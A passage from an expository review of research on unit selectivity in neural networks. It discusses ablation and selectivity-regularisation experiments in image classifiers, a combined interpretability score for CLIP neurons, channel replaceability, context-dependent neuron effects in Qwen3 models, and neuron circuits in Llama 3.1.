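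5. Repeat everything with rarer words, rarer contexts, more noise and fewer documents.

The simulation can expose problems that are easy to overlook. Suppose "bank" makes up 1% of the tokens in every document, 10% of the text is financial, and the noise has a variance of 1. The variance of each unit then divides as follows:

| Planted unit | Token share | Context share | Interaction share | Noise |
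|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Context | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Conjunction | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.98 |

A rule that classifies units with a token share below 0.5 as context-dependent would misclassify the token unit. Its response to "bank" is four times the standard deviation of the noise, but "bank" is so rare that noise accounts for most of the variance.

AUC can cause the opposite mistake when words and contexts are correlated. Suppose 90% of the occurrences of "bank" are in financial documents, compared with 10% of other words. With normally distributed noise, the context unit has an AUC of about 0.90 for "bank", although it responds equally to every word in those documents. A simulation that draws words and contexts independently would not reveal this error, so the first step uses real text.

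Comparing average responses works better. The token unit responds equally to "bank" inside and outside financial documents, while the context and conjunction units respond to it only inside them. The context unit also responds to other words in financial documents, but the conjunction unit doesn't.

These comparisons are unreliable with too little data. With the original frequencies, 5,000 positions contain about five cases of "bank" in financial documents and 45 elsewhere. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the difference of 4 between the conjunction unit's two averages has a standard error of about 1.9. A test at the 0.05 level would miss this difference about 44% of the time, leading us to misclassify the unit as a token unit. With 50,000 positions, the test would almost never miss it if the noise is independent across positions. If the noise is similar throughout each document,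 the test would need more documents.

The simulation can only reveal whether a score confuses the types of unit it includes. Useful additions would be an exclusive-or unit, a unit that responds to two unrelated words, and a gated unit with both positive and negative responses.

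## Whether selective units matter to the network

A selectivity score doesn't account for the weights that connect a unit to later layers. If those weights are all zero, even a perfect dog detector has no effect on the output. If the weights are large, a second unit with the same response can still cancel the effect by pushing the output in the opposite direction. A unit that responds about equally to every class can still be essential, for instance if it detects edges that later layers need to recognise any object.

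### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's class selectivity index predicts how much removing the unit harms the network. They used an MLP for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They set one neuron or channel at a time to zero for every test image and measured how much the network's loss rose.

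For the digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many of the most selective units made almost no difference. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, selective channels were no more important than others. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues used mutual information instead of the selectivity index.

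Part of the negative correlation could come from depth. In the convolutional networks, channels in later layers were more selective than those in early layers, and removing a channel from an early layer did more damage. Pooling all the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately and found that early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, while later layers showed no relationship. Anyone who repeats this experiment should report the correlation for each layer.

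The comparison also depends on how a channel is removed and how the effect is averaged. Suppose a channel is active only for goldfinches, one of 1,000 equally common classes. Setting it to zero changes nothing for the other 99.9% of images. If accuracy on goldfinches falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points. A channel whose removal lowers accuracy by one point in every class would look 20 times as important. Averaging accuracy or loss over all images therefore favours unselective units.

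Zhou and colleagues found losses of this kind in a 2018 reply to Morcos and colleagues. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that the reply showed removing class-selective units can lower accuracy for some classes and raise it for others, often leaving total accuracy unchanged. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit preferred. Damage should therefore be measured for each class, and a claim that a unit supports its preferred class needs evidence from that class. The ablation of sense-selective neurons in GPT-2 was a targeted test of this kind because it measured the effect on the model's ability to tell word senses apart.

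Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average response did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks than setting it to zero. A likely reason is that a selective unit is inactive for most images. If a unit's response is 10 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest, its average is 1, and fixing it there adds a false signal for the other 90% of images.

Removing one unit at a time can also miss units that have backups. Suppose two units each output 4 for a dog, and the network answers "dog" when their sum is above 3. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 4, so the answer doesn't change. Removing both makes the network miss every dog. The network uses both units, but a test of single units would find that neither matters. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that fits this explanation. The researchers confirmed the weak relationship for single units, but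 when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be beneficial.

Other studies that Leavitt and Morcos review give conflicting results. Removing units selective for the orientation of lines harmed image classification more than removing less selective units. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing other units, while Donnelly and Roegiest found mixed effects from removing a well-known sentiment neuron. A weak relationship for class selectivity thus doesn't extend to every kind of selectivity. Morcos and colleagues expressed the same reservation about their own result.

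### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had learned to work with. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The sum is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. The new term contains $\mu_{SI}$, the class selectivity index averaged over the channels in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, which has to be selective to classify images. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

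| Network and dataset | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Down 0.5 points |
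| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. In ResNet-18, even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy significantly, and the largest lowered it to about 25%. At a level of reward that had already lowered accuracy, most units still responded to at least 80% of images. The reward had therefore not simply silenced most units, which could also have produced high indices because a unit that rarely responds can have one.

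A network could also lower its average index by adding a constant to every response, without making its units any worse at separating classes. Leavitt and Morcos compared whole layers with a measure that ignores constant shifts and rotations. Networks trained with the penalty resembled each other more than they resembled ordinary networks, so the penalty had done more than add constants. A second selectivity metric also fell. Added constants could still explain part of the index's 20-fold drop, so that figure may overstate how much selectivity the networks lost.

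Another possibility is that the networks moved class selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of channels with the highest selectivity. Stronger penalties lowered this maximum on average, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Those layers still contained class-selective directions, even though their individual channels had become less selective. These results are good evidence that an image classifier can work well without class-selective channels, but they don't show that it can work well without class-selective directions near its output.

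Performance includes robustness as well as accuracy on ordinary test images, and a second 2020 paper by Leavitt and Morcos examined robustness. According to the summary by Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, networks trained for higher selectivity were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes, while networks trained for lower selectivity were more robust to naturalistic disturbances. The best level of selectivity may therefore depend on the conditions in which a network is used.

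### Selectivity early in training

If networks don't need class-selective units, it is puzzling that they learn them. To investigate, Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity in a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive groups of layers during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It fell again within a few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

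They then removed channels from most to least selective and compared the damage with that from removing them in random order. In a fully trained network, removing the most selective channels first did less damage than random removal in the first three groups, but more in the last group. Selective channels near the output therefore seem to support the network's decisions, an effect that averaging over all layers can hide.

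In the first and third groups, removing selective channels did more damage early in training than later. Even early in training, though, removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones.

The strongest evidence comes from starting the selectivity penalty at different times. Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three groups with an $\alpha$ of −20. When they applied the penalty from the start, accuracy was much lower throughout training. When they introduced it after five epochs, or even after one, the network did almost as well as without a penalty. They conclude that selectivity plays a useful role in the first epoch and that much of the selectivity in the early and middle layers of a trained network is left over from that period.

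They suggest that the network behaves almost linearly at first, so later layers can use rough class signals from earlier layers as a shortcut. They found that the activations of early and late layers were much more alike in the first few epochs than afterwards. This similarity is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that the shortcut helps the network learn.

The result may depend on the size of the penalty. With an $\alpha$ of −20, an average index of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, about as much as the classification loss of a network that guesses among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). A penalty this large might disrupt a network with random weights for reasons unrelated to class selectivity. With an $\alpha$ of −1, it made little difference whether the penalty started at once or later. When Ranadive and colleagues switched the strong penalty off after the first few epochs, the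 network took 20 or more epochs to recover, so an early lack of selectivity delayed learning but didn't prevent it.

The penalty may also have suppressed more than class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index separately for each batch of training images. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 images, each of which would contain about 226 of the 1,000 classes, most with a single image. If they also calculated the index per batch, the penalty would have discouraged a unit from responding strongly to any one image, whatever its class. Class selectivity on the full validation set did still fall.

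All of these training experiments used convolutional image classifiers and treated the selectivity of many channels as one quantity to raise or lower. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have returned to individual units in trained networks, including language models, and measured their effects in more detail.

### A combined score for ten CLIP neurons

One response to the gap between selectivity and use is to measure both and combine them. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, does this for ten channels in the last convolutional block of a CLIP image model, each associated with a concept such as fire or mushrooms. The combined score, InterpScore, is the average of four measures, each between 0 and 1:

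- Selectivity is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is Cohen's d between images of the concept and other images, with a small-sample correction.
- Causal impact reflects how far CLIP's output vector moves, relative to its length, when the channel is set to zero and when its activation is doubled.
- Robustness compares the channel's average activation on clean images with that on noisy, scrambled and adversarial versions that people can still recognise.
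- Human consistency is the share of images on which people recognised the concept, among images that activated the channel strongly and synthetic images designed to maximise its activation.

The table shows six of the ten channels.

| Concept | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
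| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

Selectivity was saturated, with a standard deviation across the ten channels of 0.00023, far smaller than the uncertainty in any one channel's score. This is partly because the formula gives 0.998 for a $d$ of 4, which leaves almost no room to distinguish higher values such as the Trump channel's 8.36. Reporting $d$ itself would have preserved any differences between the channels.

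The other measures did differ. Mushrooms and Fashion model have the same selectivity, but zeroing or doubling the channel moved CLIP's output by an average of about 9% of its length for Mushrooms and 37% for Fashion model (converted back from the 0-to-1 scale). Bocini doesn't compare these figures with those of randomly chosen channels, so they can't show whether selective channels have unusually large effects. The measure also doesn't show whether the output moved in a direction related to the concept.

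The thesis presents the greater spread of InterpScore (a standard deviation of 0.07) as an advantage over selectivity. But averaging a constant with three measures that vary will always produce more spread, even if those measures are noise. A better test is whether the score predicts something outside itself. Bocini therefore compared the average of the three measures that don't involve people with human consistency. The reported results are a rank correlation of 0.33, with a p-value of 0.35, and a gain in explained variance of about 0.20 over selectivity alone. With ten channels, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at 0.05.

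The thesis's table doesn't support even this modest gain. The scores for the ten channels give a rank correlation of 0.09, and the average of the three measures explains only 0.4% of the variance in human consistency, so the gain over selectivity can't be larger than that. The thesis also reports a trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the scores in the table give a correlation of 0.02.

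InterpScore weights its four measures equally, but human consistency influences the score most because it varies much more than the others. Across the ten channels, InterpScore has a correlation of 0.86 with human consistency and 0.01 with causal impact. In this sample, you therefore can't tell from a channel's InterpScore how much the channel affects CLIP's output, although causal impact is one of the score's four components. The four values are more useful when reported separately, as Bocini also recommends.

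Bocini picked ten highly selective channels out of 2,560, so the study can show that equally selective channels differ in their effects, but not whether selectivity predicts those effects in general. A random sample of the layer's channels, covering the full range of selectivity, could show whether it does.

### Task information and replaceability

Combining measures can hide why a unit matters. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, separate how much information a channel carries about the task from how easily other channels in its layer could replace it. They studied five copies each of three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

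They define the task variable $T$ as the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. It is positive when the network is right, and larger when it is right by a wide margin. A channel's task information is

$$I(T;Y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2),$$

where $Y$ is the channel's average activation on an image and $\rho$ is its correlation with $T$. They apply the same formula to pairs of channels and average over the other channels in the layer to measure how much a channel overlaps with its peers. They also estimate how strongly each channel responds to variation in its input.

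Within a layer, this input measure was almost unrelated to task information, with an average rank correlation of 0.01. The correlation was about 0.7 in untrained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks and fell during training. In a trained network, task information is therefore not a proxy for the properties that affect replaceability, or vice versa.

To find out whether task information or predictability from other channels matters when a channel is removed, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time without retraining, then tried replacing a removed channel with a prediction from eight others in its layer. When removal had noticeably raised the loss, the replacement lowered it in 84% of cases and typically undid 69% of the increase. The amount undone correlated at 0.42 with how well the other channels could predict the missing one, and at 0.23 with the missing channel's task information.

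They also compared channels with similar task information. Among these, recovery had a correlation of 0.22 with predictability and close to zero with task information. The second figure is weak evidence, because task information hardly varies among channels matched on it. The correlations of 0.42 and 0.23 are the fairer comparison.

The same distinction helped in pruning, which removes many channels to make a network smaller. In all three networks, the best method based on input response and overlap preserved 7 to 10 percentage points more accuracy than the best method based on task information, on average over a range of network sizes. In VGG-16, however, removing the channels with the smallest weights worked better than either.

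These results explain how a unit can be selective and informative, yet be removed with little harm. When that happens, the next step is to check how well the rest of the layer can predict the unit's response. A good prediction suggests that other units can make up for its loss. A poor one makes it more likely that the network doesn't need the information. Later layers could also compensate, however, and Safaai and colleagues measured replaceability mainly within a layer.

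Task information in this sense differs from class selectivity. A channel that responds only to tigers has a class selectivity index of 1, but if the network is about as confident with tigers as with other classes, the channel's response barely correlates with $T$ and its task information is close to zero. The study therefore doesn't show directly that class selectivity is unrelated to replaceability. Testing that would require computing the index for the same 2,720 channels.

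### The same change in different contexts

Even when a unit clearly affects the output, the effect can depend on the context. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied how language models choose a number when asked for one in a range such as 1 to 30. They selected one MLP neuron in each of three related Qwen3 models because changing its activation changed the chosen number.

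They raised and lowered the neuron's activation slightly around a fixed value and recorded the change in the log probability of each possible first digit, from 1 to 9. They then used cosine similarity to compare the resulting lists of nine changes across seven ranges of permitted numbers. A similarity of 1 between two ranges means that the neuron shifts the log probabilities of the nine digits in the same proportions in both.

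| Model | Direct effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.996 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.998 | 0.78 |

The direct effect is what the neuron's output vector would do to the digits if it went straight to the model's output. This effect is nearly the same in every context because the neuron's weights don't change. The full effect also includes later layers' responses, and it varied considerably between contexts. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of later MLP layers fixed, between 60% and 85% of the difference between contexts disappeared. Later layers can also weaken an effect. In one test, the full effect for numbers between 21 and 40 was about a third as large as the direct effect.

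A unit can therefore respond to the same token in every context, with a token share of 1, and still affect the output differently from one context to the next. The methods for separating token from context measure only the response. Anyone who uses only a neuron's weights, or an ablation on one kind of text, to describe its effect on the output needs to check whether the description holds in other contexts.

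Changing a neuron's activation can shift the model's probabilities without changing its answer. In Qwen3-4B, Huang and Liu changed the neuron's activation just before the model answered. For one prompt, this lowered the log odds of "7" against "5" as the second digit by 0.42 from a starting value of 0.39, and the answer changed from 17 to 15. For a differently worded prompt, a slightly larger change in activation lowered the log odds by 0.36 from a starting value of 10.9, and the answer stayed at 17. Counting only changed answers would suggest that the neuron mattered for the first prompt and not for the second, although its effect on the log odds was similar in both.

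A neuron that can steer the output may have little to do with the model's ordinary behaviour. Huang and Liu set a selected neuron in Qwen3-4B to zero, which raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77% for new wordings of a request for a number between 1 and 40. They also compared ordinary requests with requests to give every number an equal chance. The answers differed greatly, but swapping the neuron's activation between the two kinds of request closed less than 2% of the gap in each of the three models. In a related test in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, swapping the model's whole running state at that layer closed 42% and 35% of the gap, while swapping the neuron alone moved the output slightly in the wrong direction.

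Steering thus shows that a neuron can affect the output, while swapping in naturally occurring values shows how much it contributes to a particular difference in behaviour. These results show that a single measured effect can be misleading, but they don't show how common such variation is, because they come from one neuron per model, chosen for its strong effect on a narrow task.

### Small sets of neurons that control a behaviour

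Arora and colleagues provide evidence that neurons are still worth studying in language models, despite the weak results for single units. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour, and compared those made of neurons with those made of sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B.

The task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. If $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs, then

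$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where "none" means that every unit has its average activation. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. They also ran the reverse test, in which they replaced the circuit and kept everything else. Its score, called completeness, should be 0, because a good circuit leaves nothing behind that can do the same job. This guards against the problem of backups, since a circuit that left out a backup unit would fail.

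About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, on sentences the researchers had not used to choose the neurons. Circuits of autoencoder features had to be about the same size. One neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two units. The sentences followed simple templates, so messier tasks may need many more neurons.

The result depends on using hidden activations instead of MLP outputs, and also on how each neuron's importance is estimated. With integrated gradients, a common method that averages the model's sensitivity over several steps between two inputs, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits. The difference disappeared with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear for each input and traces the output back in a single pass. Earlier findings that neurons are unsuitable for circuits may therefore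 partly reflect weaknesses in the methods used.

This means that a single neuron is a reasonable unit for measuring selectivity, and that an autoencoder feature isn't automatically a better one. But Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, not by their selectivity, so even a small circuit could consist of neurons that each respond to many things. Comparing the selectivity of the 200 neurons with that of the others would show whether selective neurons are more likely to belong to the circuit.

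A second experiment combined descriptions of neurons with tests of their effects. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for this question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer, although its neurons also had fitting descriptions.

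One neuron from the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this kind. Rescaling its activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions. Its automatic description was the word "is" in text about state capitals, so it seems to depend on both token and context, like the conjunction unit. The change in output matches what the neuron appears to respond to, which is much stronger evidence than a description or a selectivity score alone.
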